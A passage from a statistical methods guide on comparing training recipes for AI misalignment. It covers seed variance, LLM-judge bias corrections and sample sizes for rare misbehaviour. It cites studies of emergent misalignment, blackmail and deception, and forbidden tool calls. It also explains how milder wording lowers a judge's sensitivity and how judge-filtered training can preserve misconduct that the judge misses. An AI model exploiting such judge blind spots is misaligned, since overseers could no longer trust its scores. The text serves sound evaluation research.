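The smallest possible p-value is larger when runs are paired by seed, because the analyst can only swap labels within each pair. Four pairs give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possibilities and a smallest p-value of 0.125. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved at different points in the pre-training of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. With correct answers rewarded, a late checkpoint finished 81 points higher on arithmetic than an early one, averaged over four shared seeds. The difference is clearly real, but the p-value was still 0.125. A non-significant permutation test on so few runs carries almost no information,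 and the size of the gap relative to the spread is a better guide.

Pairing also halves the degrees of freedom. With three pairs, a difference needs a t-value of 4.30 to be significant, compared with 2.78 for three separate runs per arm. Pairing therefore helps only if the scores of runs that share a seed have a correlation of about 0.6 or more. With five pairs, the threshold falls to about 0.3. Two arms with the same data order and starting weights might be correlated that strongly if their recipes differ only slightly. A recipe that adds a large dataset changes the order of all the training data, so there is little reason to expect much correlation.

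### How large is the variation in practice?

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a safety score varied between training runs. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through one dataset, changing the seed could move the score from 0.73 to 0.82.

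Some of that spread is response noise, since the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 independent responses per score, this noise would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the highest and lowest of five scores would typically differ by 4.6 points from noise alone. The observed range was 9 points, which suggests that this recipe has a run-to-run standard deviation of roughly 3 points on top of this noise. This recipe was the worst case among many, so its figure overstates the typical run-to-run variation. Fraser and colleagues also evaluated a single fine-tuned model five times without retraining it, and the scores still varied enough to affect a researcher's interpretation.

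Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful for every combination and seed, so the main finding held. Finer comparisons were less reliable. Sampling at a higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one training run might have concluded the opposite.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who were teaching models to reason in Greek, retrained one configuration of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. By then they had spent weeks on the project and built five additional training datasets to fix what they took for a data problem. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions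 they had already written down.

The range of three runs is a lenient threshold for comparing recipes. The runs' standard deviation is 4.4 points, so two single runs of one recipe would differ by more than 12 points about 5% of the time. With only three runs, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The low run may also be a different kind of outcome, because its model failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%.

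Noise this large undermines null results as much as positive ones. Under the heading "Data selection does nothing", the same paper compares a model trained on 15,607 carefully selected examples, which scored 69.5, with one trained on 15,607 random examples, which scored 69.0. With one run each and a standard deviation of 4.4, the 95% interval for the benefit of selection runs from about −12 to +13 points, so the experiment cannot distinguish a useless method from a very good one.

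In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment, fine-tuning had a much clearer effect on the length of the model's reasoning than on its accuracy. It cut the typical reasoning from about 1,000 words to 150, a change some 80 times the standard deviation between runs, while the effects on accuracy were about as large as the noise or smaller. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also argue that behavioural measures were stable where accuracy was not. However, reasoning length was 132, 148 and 152 words in the three runs, which in proportion to its average is slightly more variation than accuracy showed (7% against 6%).

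Other behavioural measures vary a great deal. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds. For models with 32 billion parameters, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 percentage points. In the same experiments, two failure rates, of 17% and 49%, had standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points. Two models can solve the same number of problems but fail differently on the rest, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that a model's behaviour is stable because its benchmark score is.

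The share of problems solved varied a little more at 7 billion parameters (0.7 to 1.0 points), which fits the common view that larger models train more predictably. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents trained a model with 4 billion parameters, found standard deviations mostly between 1 and 3 points over three seeds, but 5.6 on mathematics for one agent and 6.9 on programming for another. Each of these estimates comes from three runs, so twofold or threefold differences between them may be due to chance.

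### When the seed decides whether an effect appears

Repeating the training can change whether a model shows emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. They scored 720 responses per checkpoint for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the eleven models with results for both seeds, two (DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B) were significantly less aligned after the insecure code on both seeds, three on only one, and six on neither. The main results table lists seven models without the effect, rather than the six given in the main text, because it includes Llama-3.1-8B, which the appendix reports as having no effect on the first seed and no result for the second.

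Counting significant seeds is a crude way to combine them. Each test compares two checkpoints and accounts only for response noise, so it can detect a difference that another seed would reverse. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure code lowered alignment by 0.33 points on one seed and raised it by 0.37 on the other, and the rise was statistically significant (p = 0.04). A fixed threshold also exaggerates disagreement between seeds. Llama-3.1-70B counts as inconsistent because only one of its two effects was significant (0.99, p = 0.051, and 2.06, p < 0.001), yet its average effect of 1.5 is larger than the 1.1 of Qwen3-235B, which counts as consistent. Reporting the average effect with an interval based on both seeds would show how large the effect is, although two seeds give a very wide interval.

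An average can mislead when runs fall into separate groups. *Probe with Participation Trophies* rewarded answers at random, regardless of whether they were correct. One OLMo-2 checkpoint started at 13.5% on arithmetic and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight seeds. Four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the rest gained little or lost ground, so no run's gain was close to the average. *Probe with Participation Trophies* therefore also reports how many runs gained more than ten points. For this checkpoint it was four of eight, with a 95% interval of 16% to 84% for the proportion.

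Another experiment in the same paper shows that an intervention can change the spread of scores without clearly changing the average. Starting from a later checkpoint, 32 runs trained on random text preceded by a maths instruction, and another 32 trained on random text alone. Average accuracy fell by 3.0 points with the instruction and 0.1 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The typical size of the change, up or down, was 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 without it (p < 0.001). If misbehaviour scores showed the same pattern, a laboratory that trains its final model only once would be more likely to get a very bad model from the recipe with the larger spread. Comparing averages would miss this risk, and three runs per arm would be unlikely to reveal it.

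### When another run costs too much

Repeating the training is often too expensive. Fraser and colleagues note that experiments on fine-tuning and safety usually consist of one run for this reason, even though the models are often small. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect reliably, and could not afford them. Training a frontier model may occupy a large part of a company's computers, so a second full run just to measure noise is not feasible.

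The objection is weaker when the intervention comes late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning took 43 steps on 5,400 examples. Repeating a stage like that takes little compute compared with training the original model, and it is the only stage that has to be repeated to support a claim about its effect on this starting model. The compute needed is a serious obstacle for changes to pre-training and for long reinforcement learning.

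Laboratories can then experiment on smaller or shorter runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method for predicting the result of a long run from its cheap early part. It fits an S-shaped curve,

r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where r₀ is the starting performance, C the computation spent, A the ceiling, C_mid the computation at which half the gain has arrived, and B a measure of how steeply performance rises. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which introduced the method, repeated one recipe three times and put the error margin of the ceiling at ±0.02. A laboratory could compare recipes by their fitted ceilings, provided that they differ by clearly more than this margin.

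These curves describe success at the trained task, and misbehaviour need not follow them. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and almost no effect in those with 4 to 8 billion. A laboratory testing a remedy on one of the small models would have had almost no misalignment to reduce. The variation between seeds may also differ between small and large models. The two seeds gave effects of 3.06 and 4.42 for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 0.22 and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A small model is useful for discarding recipes that fail even there, but a success needs confirmation at a larger scale.

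Another option is to estimate the run-to-run variance from earlier experiments. If a laboratory already knows that σ is about 4 points, it can judge a comparison with one run per arm. In the example above, the gap would have to exceed 1.96 × 6.4 = 12.5 points. The 12-point drop, from 15% to 3%, that Kutasov and colleagues reported for better-reasoned transcripts would be slightly too small, although scores near zero probably vary less between runs than scores near 16%.

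The borrowed figure must be accurate and relevant. Kirouane and Petrocheilos warn that theirs comes from one configuration of one model family, and that applying it elsewhere is an assumption. Pooling repeated runs across several recipes improves accuracy. When a single recipe is run three times, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. Running ten recipes twice each gives ten degrees of freedom and narrows the interval to 0.7 to 1.75 times the estimate.

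Schreiber and Goldstein's published effects show both the benefit and the risk of pooling variance across models. When each model is tested separately, its two differences, one per seed, leave one degree of freedom and a critical value of 12.7. None of the eleven models with both seeds reaches it, not even DeepSeek-V3.1. Pooling the variance between seeds across all eleven gives a standard deviation of 0.53 per difference and a critical value of 2.20, so an average effect above 0.83 is significant. DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-70B are well above that threshold. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base also passes, and GPT-OSS-20B passes in the opposite direction, as if insecure code had improved it. But the p-values that Schreiber and Goldstein report for these last two models imply that response noise alone had a standard deviation of about 1.0 per difference, twice the pooled figure, so the pooled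 variance is too small for them and the test is invalid.

Researchers who can neither repeat training runs nor borrow an estimate of the variance between them can limit their claims to the particular checkpoints they tested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained one run for each combination of model and dataset, and notes that its uncertainty estimates leave out the variability across fine-tuning runs. Its scores are enough to show that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, but not that a given dataset reliably causes one kind of misbehaviour in a given model.

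Single runs can still support a broader claim if there are many of them and they all test the same question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that deception rose especially consistently across its models, and chance differences between runs would not usually all go in the same direction. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same principle for the one accuracy effect that they kept. They had trained 15 variants on different data, some with a second training phase and some without. The two groups differed by 6.9 points on average, with a permutation p-value of 0.0008, whereas no single pair of variants could have established the effect of the second phase. The result applies to the phase averaged over these datasets, and it required no extra runs because the variants had already been trained for other reasons.

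## When does the judge distort the comparison?

Adding prompts, responses or training runs does not remove a judge's systematic errors. Their effect on a comparison can be calculated from the judge's two error rates and the true rate of misbehaviour in each arm.

### From the true rate to the judged rate

A judge that sorts transcripts into misaligned and acceptable can miss misconduct or raise a false alarm. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of misaligned transcripts that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of acceptable transcripts that it passes. If the true rate of misalignment is p, the judge rightly flags a share Se × p of all transcripts and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp)(1 − p). Together these give

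judged rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + J × p

where J = Se + Sp − 1. This quantity, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags misaligned and acceptable transcripts equally often.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has a J of 0.75. It reports a true rate of 20% as 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 20%, because the misses and false alarms cancel. It reports a true rate of 10% as 12.5%, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5. When sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, the term 1 − Sp cancels and the judged difference is always J times the true one. The judged difference then has the right direction for any judge that beats chance, and the main problem is a loss of power. In this example, detecting the smaller difference equally reliably takes nearly twice as many responses.

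False alarms also set a minimum for the measured misconduct rate. If the judge's specificity is 95%, a checkpoint that never misbehaves still scores 5%. Kutasov and colleagues reported rates of 3% and 1%, so the judge's average specificity on those checkpoints' transcripts was, chance aside, at least about 97% and 99% respectively. Those rates don't measure how much misconduct the judge missed.

### When the errors differ between arms

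An intervention can change how a model words its misconduct without changing how often it occurs. Suppose both arms misbehave 20% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses in each. The treated model describes the same actions in milder language, which lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.40. The judged rate is then 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 20% in the control arm and 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 12% in the treated arm. With 400 responses per arm, this difference is about three standard errors, so it would be mistaken for a real effect.

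Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the general formula. With ΔSe and ΔSp for the changes in sensitivity and specificity from the control arm to the treated arm,

judged difference = J × true difference + ΔSe × p − ΔSp × (1 − p)

where J belongs to the control arm and p is the true rate in the treated arm. In the example this is 0 − 0.40 × 20 = −8 points. Much smaller changes can reverse a result. Schultzberg's own example counts good responses instead of bad ones. The treated arm truly improves by 2 points, to 65%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the control arm. If its sensitivity is three points lower on the treated arm, the judged difference is 0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline.

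Missed cases are weighted by p and false alarms by 1 − p, so false alarms affect the judged rate more when misbehaviour is rare. If the true rate is 3%, losing 40 points of sensitivity lowers the judged rate by only 1.2 points, while gaining one point of specificity lowers it by 0.97 points. A small drop in false alarms can therefore look like a successful intervention.

Sometimes a laboratory can only set a limit on how far sensitivity and specificity differ between arms. The true difference then lies between (judged difference − limit)/J and (judged difference + limit)/J. In Schultzberg's example, a limit of three points gives a range of −3.8 to +3.2 points, so even the direction of the true difference is unknown.

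Another approach is to ask how much the judge's errors would have to differ between the models being compared to explain the whole result. *RAW* (2026), a study of how people respond when deployed models refuse their requests, calculates how much mislabelling it would take to reverse the sign of each estimate. The same reasoning applies to the results of Kutasov and colleagues. Assuming the judge raised no false alarms, a drop in its sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.61 could account for the entire fall from 22% to 15%. To account for the fall from 15% to 3%, its sensitivity would have to drop from 0.90 to 0.18. Training on better-reasoned transcripts may well change how a model talks about its actions, but it seems unlikely to reduce the judge's sensitivity to something as concrete as blackmail by a factor of five.

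### Do real judges behave this way?

Wording alone can change a judge's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, in other styles. New human labels agreed with the old ones at least 99% of the time. A judge from the HarmBench safety benchmark missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original wording and 36% in a storytelling style. Its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%. If an intervention gave a model this storytelling style but left its true rate of harmful responses at 20%, the rate measured by this judge would fall from 35% to 24%.

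The effect depends on the judge. With another judge, LLaMA Guard 3, the story style changed the share of missed responses from 4% to 2%, a difference of one response out of 50. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that judges validated on one model's outputs became less accurate on other models' outputs. A judge's published accuracy may therefore not apply to either arm of a new experiment.

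Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured how much such errors distort a comparison. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer decided whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The study compared prompts rather than training recipes, but the arithmetic is the same. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 score of 0.916. (F1 combines the share of flagged responses that were correctly flagged with the share of true cases found.) But the false-alarm rate ranged from 3% (1 of 38 responses) under one prompt to 33% (7 of 21) under another, though a joint test did not establish that the prompts differed (p = 0.11).

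Crayton provides stronger evidence from a larger check on matched cases, comparing the scorer with a separate language model used as the reference rater on 300 combinations of model and question. In the scorer's results, telling a model that it surely knew the answer produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than neutrally asking it to reconsider. In the reference rater's results, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). A second difference was 11.3 points with the scorer and 7.0 with the reference rater, and a third barely changed. The experiment shows that the size of an effect can depend heavily on the grader, but since neither grader was human, it does not show which was right.

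### Correcting the judged rate with human labels

With human labels for some of the transcripts, an analyst can estimate the judge's errors and remove them. The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from medical screening, reverses the formula for the judged rate. People label a sample that the judge has also graded. The transcripts they call misaligned give an estimate of sensitivity, and the rest give an estimate of specificity. The analyst then solves for p:

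true rate = (judged rate + Sp − 1) / J

In the example with milder wording, the control arm gives (0.20 − 0.05)/0.75 = 20%. The treated arm, with its own sensitivity of 0.40, gives (0.12 − 0.05)/0.35 = 20%, so the false improvement disappears.

The correction adds uncertainty, because the estimates of sensitivity and specificity have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

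[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

where q is the judged rate on n transcripts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled transcripts that are acceptable and misaligned. Only the first term shrinks when the judge grades more transcripts. Dividing by J² inflates all three, so a weak judge makes the corrected rate very imprecise.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids that division. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled transcripts, and adds this gap to the judge's average on the rest:

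true rate = judged rate on unlabelled transcripts + (human rate − judged rate on labelled transcripts)

If the judge flags 12% of the treated transcripts and people find 20% of the labelled ones misaligned, the correction is 8 points and the result is 20%. A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

true rate = human rate + λ × (judged rate on unlabelled transcripts − judged rate on labelled transcripts)

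Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The analyst picks the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate, and this λ is lower when the judge is worse.

The table compares these methods on the milder-wording example, where the true difference is zero. In each arm, the judge alone grades 1,000 transcripts, and both the judge and people label another 200 chosen at random. The last row uses human labels from the control arm only.

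| Method | Expected difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −8.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 4.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, each arm calibrated separately | 0 | 7.3 points |
| PPI | 0 | 3.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on the control arm | −10.7 points | 2.4 points |

With separate calibration, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels. PPI++ is more precise than the human labels alone, but the 1,000 extra judgements in each arm add only about as much precision as 90 more human labels would. These standard errors apply to two fixed checkpoints, so a claim about recipes must also account for run-to-run variance.

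This ranking holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

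Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI, which applies when the labelled sample and the evaluation contain different shares of misaligned transcripts. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased in this case, provided sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, while PPI does not. This matters when a laboratory reuses an old labelled dataset, but labelling a random sample from each arm avoids the problem.

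### Calibrating on one arm only

Human labels are expensive. Measuring the judge's errors once, on an existing model, and applying them to every new variant reduces the number of labels needed, but it can make the comparison less accurate. In the last row of the table, the judge alone is wrong by 8 points, and the correction makes the error larger because it divides a spurious difference by J. The corrected difference is also 4.5 standard errors from zero.

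Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in simulations where one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. Fiedler held J at 0.3 for one model and raised it in steps for the other. By the time the two values differed by 0.3, Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration was more biased than the uncorrected judge, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++, calibrated on each model separately, stayed close to its nominal 95% coverage.

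The failure was worse on real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key supplies the true labels. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
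|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Calibrating on Qwen attributed the whole shortfall to Gemma's ability, and the correction magnified it. (Some of these rejections may have been fair verdicts on poor reasoning that reached the right option by luck. The judge would then have been measuring something slightly different from the answer key.)

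PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. With a J of only 0.09 for Gemma, the judge was too weak for any formula to extract much information from it. PPI++ therefore relied mostly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma's lead was probably larger by chance than it was overall.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out shared calibration, but an interval that includes zero does not justify it. On mathematics questions the interval for ΔJ included zero, yet shared calibration gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead when the two models were almost exactly equal.

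ΔJ can be zero even when the bias is large. Suppose the judge is more lenient towards the treated arm, so that its sensitivity is 5 points lower there and its specificity 5 points higher. J is then the same in both arms, but the leniency lowers the treated arm's judged rate by 5 points, whatever the true rate is. An analyst therefore needs to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler's checklist includes both.

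### Which transcripts should people label?

Transcripts from both arms have to be labelled, since only the treated arm's transcripts can show how the judge handles the treated model's wording. The simplest choice is to label a random sample of responses to the same prompts in each arm. If each arm has several training runs, the sample should include responses from every run, because wording may also differ between runs. The labellers should use the judge's grading criteria, without knowing which arm a transcript comes from or the judge's verdict.

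Checking whether the judge's errors differ between arms takes more labels than many audits collect. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates of around 20–30% requires 292 acceptable responses per arm. With 48 labelled responses per arm, one of Crayton's differences had an interval from −14.6 to 19.7 points after a Rogan–Gladen correction.

Rare behaviour makes sensitivity especially hard to estimate. At a true rate of 3%, a random sample of 200 transcripts contains about six misaligned ones. If the judge catches five of the six, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%. It is more efficient to label all the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others. Suppose a judge flags 30 of 1,000 transcripts, and people confirm 24 of them. They also read 200 of the 970 unflagged transcripts and find two that are misaligned. Each of these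 200 stands for 4.85 unflagged transcripts, so the estimated total is 24 + 2 × 4.85 = 33.7, or 3.4%. (Choosing further transcripts after seeing the first labels raises problems that belong with early stopping.)

The weighting is essential. Crayton also audited 550 responses chosen mostly because they were hard to grade, and the scorer's F1 score on them was only 0.669. Such a sample is good for finding failures, but its error rates do not apply to the full evaluation.

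Human annotators also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that when their labels are wrong, the estimated sensitivity and specificity measure the judge's agreement with the annotators rather than its accuracy. Neither correction would then remove a bias that the annotators share with the judge. If thoughtful-sounding reasoning makes both the annotators and the judge more forgiving of the same misconduct, the corrected comparison will still favour the arm whose reasoning sounds more thoughtful.

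### Repeatable and valid are different things

Alignment papers often check a judge by running it again or by comparing it with another model. Schreiber and Goldstein did both for 100 of the sentence completions in their study of emergent misalignment. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the completions three times at temperature zero and gave 94% of them the same score each time. The *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores due to differences between completions rather than repeated grading, was 0.98.

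Agreement with another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was much weaker. *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.63, just under the conventional minimum of 0.667. The two judges' scores differed by an average of 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of completions a score of 0 or 10, compared with 39% for Claude.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that their comparison of insecure and secure code is robust because Claude scored consistently and the two judges' rankings were moderately correlated (0.60). But a judge that misses politely worded threats will miss them on every repeat, which raises the intraclass correlation. Judges can also rank completions similarly and still disagree about the size of the difference between arms. In this sample, Claude scored completions from the insecure-code models 1.04 points higher than those from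 the secure-code models, while GPT-4.1-mini scored them 0.54 points higher. Neither figure measures the effect of insecure code, because the sample was balanced across score levels, and with 100 completions the gap between the judges could easily be chance. The check included no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was more accurate.

### Setting up the judge

To reduce the risk of distortion, the evaluator should remove model names, file names and any system prompt that reveals which arm a transcript comes from before anyone collects judgements. The judge may still respond to differences in style between the arms. To check for this, the evaluator could borrow the method of Eiras and colleagues, rewriting both arms' responses in a common style and seeing whether the difference in results remains. People would need to confirm on a sample that the rewriting has not altered the conduct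 being judged.

The evaluator should also mix transcripts from both arms in random order and grade them in one batch. Suppose a laboratory grades the control arm in March and the treated arm in June, and between the two dates an update to the judge lowers its specificity from 0.95 to 0.92. A true rate of 20% would then appear as 20% in March and 22.4% in June. Using a dated version of the judge with a fixed prompt, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with Claude Haiku 4.5, prevents most of this drift. If the judge has to change, the laboratory can regrade the stored control transcripts.

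Using several judges shows how far a result depends on the grader. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) notes that choosing a model to label data means choosing its pattern of errors. Reporting the difference between arms for each judge is therefore more informative than reporting only a pooled score. A majority vote helps when the judges err independently. For example, three judges with a sensitivity of 0.80 each would reach 0.90 together. The vote helps much less if milder wording misleads all three, which is plausible for models trained on similar data.

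The judge should not be a model that helped to train the treated arm. Schultzberg mentions self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own writing. If Claude writes the training examples and then grades the results, it may score the treated arm higher because that arm's responses sound more like Claude's.

Filtering training data with the same judge creates a more direct problem. Suppose 20 of every 100 candidate transcripts are misaligned, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 removes those it flags. It discards 16 of the misaligned transcripts and 4 of the acceptable ones. Of the 80 that remain, 4 are misaligned, and they are the kind that this judge misses. A model that imitated the filtered data would misbehave 5% of the time, and a highly repeatable judge would probably miss nearly all of it. Reinforcement learning can make this worse,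 because the model keeps trying new responses and training strengthens whatever the judge rewards, including misconduct it misses. A laboratory that filters its training transcripts with a language model, as Kutasov and colleagues did, should therefore grade the evaluation with a different model and check that model against human labels from both arms.

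## How many prompts and training runs does a comparison need?

Before training anything, an experimenter who knows roughly how noisy the scores will be can also use the standard errors from the earlier sections to work out how many prompts and runs are needed to detect an effect of a given size.

### From the smallest effect to the sample size

For this calculation, the experimenter chooses the smallest effect worth detecting, an acceptable false positive rate (usually 5%), and the power to detect that effect (usually 80%). The smallest effect worth detecting is the smallest change that would alter a decision, such as whether to add a dataset to the next model's training.

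Suppose the true difference is Δ and the observed difference has a standard error of SE. A two-sided test at 5% declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 SE. Observed gaps scatter around Δ, and 80% of them are larger than Δ − 0.84 SE. The test therefore has 80% power when Δ − 0.84 SE equals 1.96 SE, which means

Δ = 2.80 × SE

For two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n independent responses, the squared standard error is [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. Substituting this and solving for n gives

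n per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For 90% power it becomes 10.5. Detecting a fall from 22% to 15% takes about 480 responses per arm, and an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many.

If the number of responses is fixed, the same equation gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that the design detects with the stated power. With 400 responses per arm at these rates, the minimum detectable effect is 7.7 points.

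A null result is hard to interpret without the minimum detectable effect. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether blocking an AI agent's forbidden tool calls deters it from attempting them, and found no significant change in any of six models. With about 252 trials per group, the minimum detectable effect was 10 to 13 points, so they concluded that a smaller deterrent effect remained possible. The true minimum is probably somewhat larger, because the trials included three repeats of each configuration.

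Sometimes the minimum detectable effect is larger than the effect researchers are looking for. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) trained an agent for text-based household tasks with and without extra information about how its attempts had ended. The plan required a difference of at least 5 points. After six updates, the 95% interval for the difference on 128 shared tasks ran from −10.2 to 7.0 points. That implies a standard error of 4.4 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 12 points. Zhang rightly treats the question as unresolved.

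### Rare behaviour

Halving a misbehaviour rate is much harder to detect when the rate is already low.

| Fall in the rate | Prompts per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 55 |
| 20% to 10% | 197 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 903 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |

At low rates, the number of prompts per arm needed to detect a halving is about 47 divided by the starting rate, because power depends on the number of events. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per arm, which yield about 47 events in one arm and 23 in the other. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs 3,679 per arm.

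Public safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Power was 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts) and 59.3% for the largest suite, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. These figures match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on AdvBench would have only about 15% power. Half of the suites had adequate power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

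The audit compares sample sizes at an assumed rate and does not rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things; XSTest, for example, tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Kaur treats the prompts as independent, so the real power is lower when many prompts share a template.

### What zero events establish

A model with a true misbehaviour rate of p shows no misbehaviour in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If none is observed, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, or roughly 3/n. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, that bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts would still show no misbehaviour on a run of 520 prompts 59% of the time.

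Kaur points out that a suite too small to compare two models can still be large enough to bound one model's rate. At a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, so seeing none rules out a 1% rate at the 95% confidence level. Kaur also shows that seeing no events in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is considerable evidence for the lower rate.

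A model with a true rate of 0.5% would produce no events on 520 prompts only 7% of the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of showing that this model's rate is below 1% needs about 2,000 prompts and must allow up to 12 events. The comparable one-sided test against a second model with a rate of 1% takes 3,679 prompts on each model, or 7,358 in total. Comparing two models takes more prompts because both measured rates have sampling error, whereas a fixed limit has none.

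If the behaviour never appears in either arm, the results show that both rates are low, but not which is lower. Even if an intervention eliminates the behaviour, the control arm needs at least six events for Fisher's exact test to give p < 0.05 with arms of equal size. At a control rate of 1%, each arm needs about 790 prompts for an 80% chance of at least six events in the control arm.

### Savings from pairing

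If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the sample size depends on the variance of the differences. Miller gives

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / Δ²

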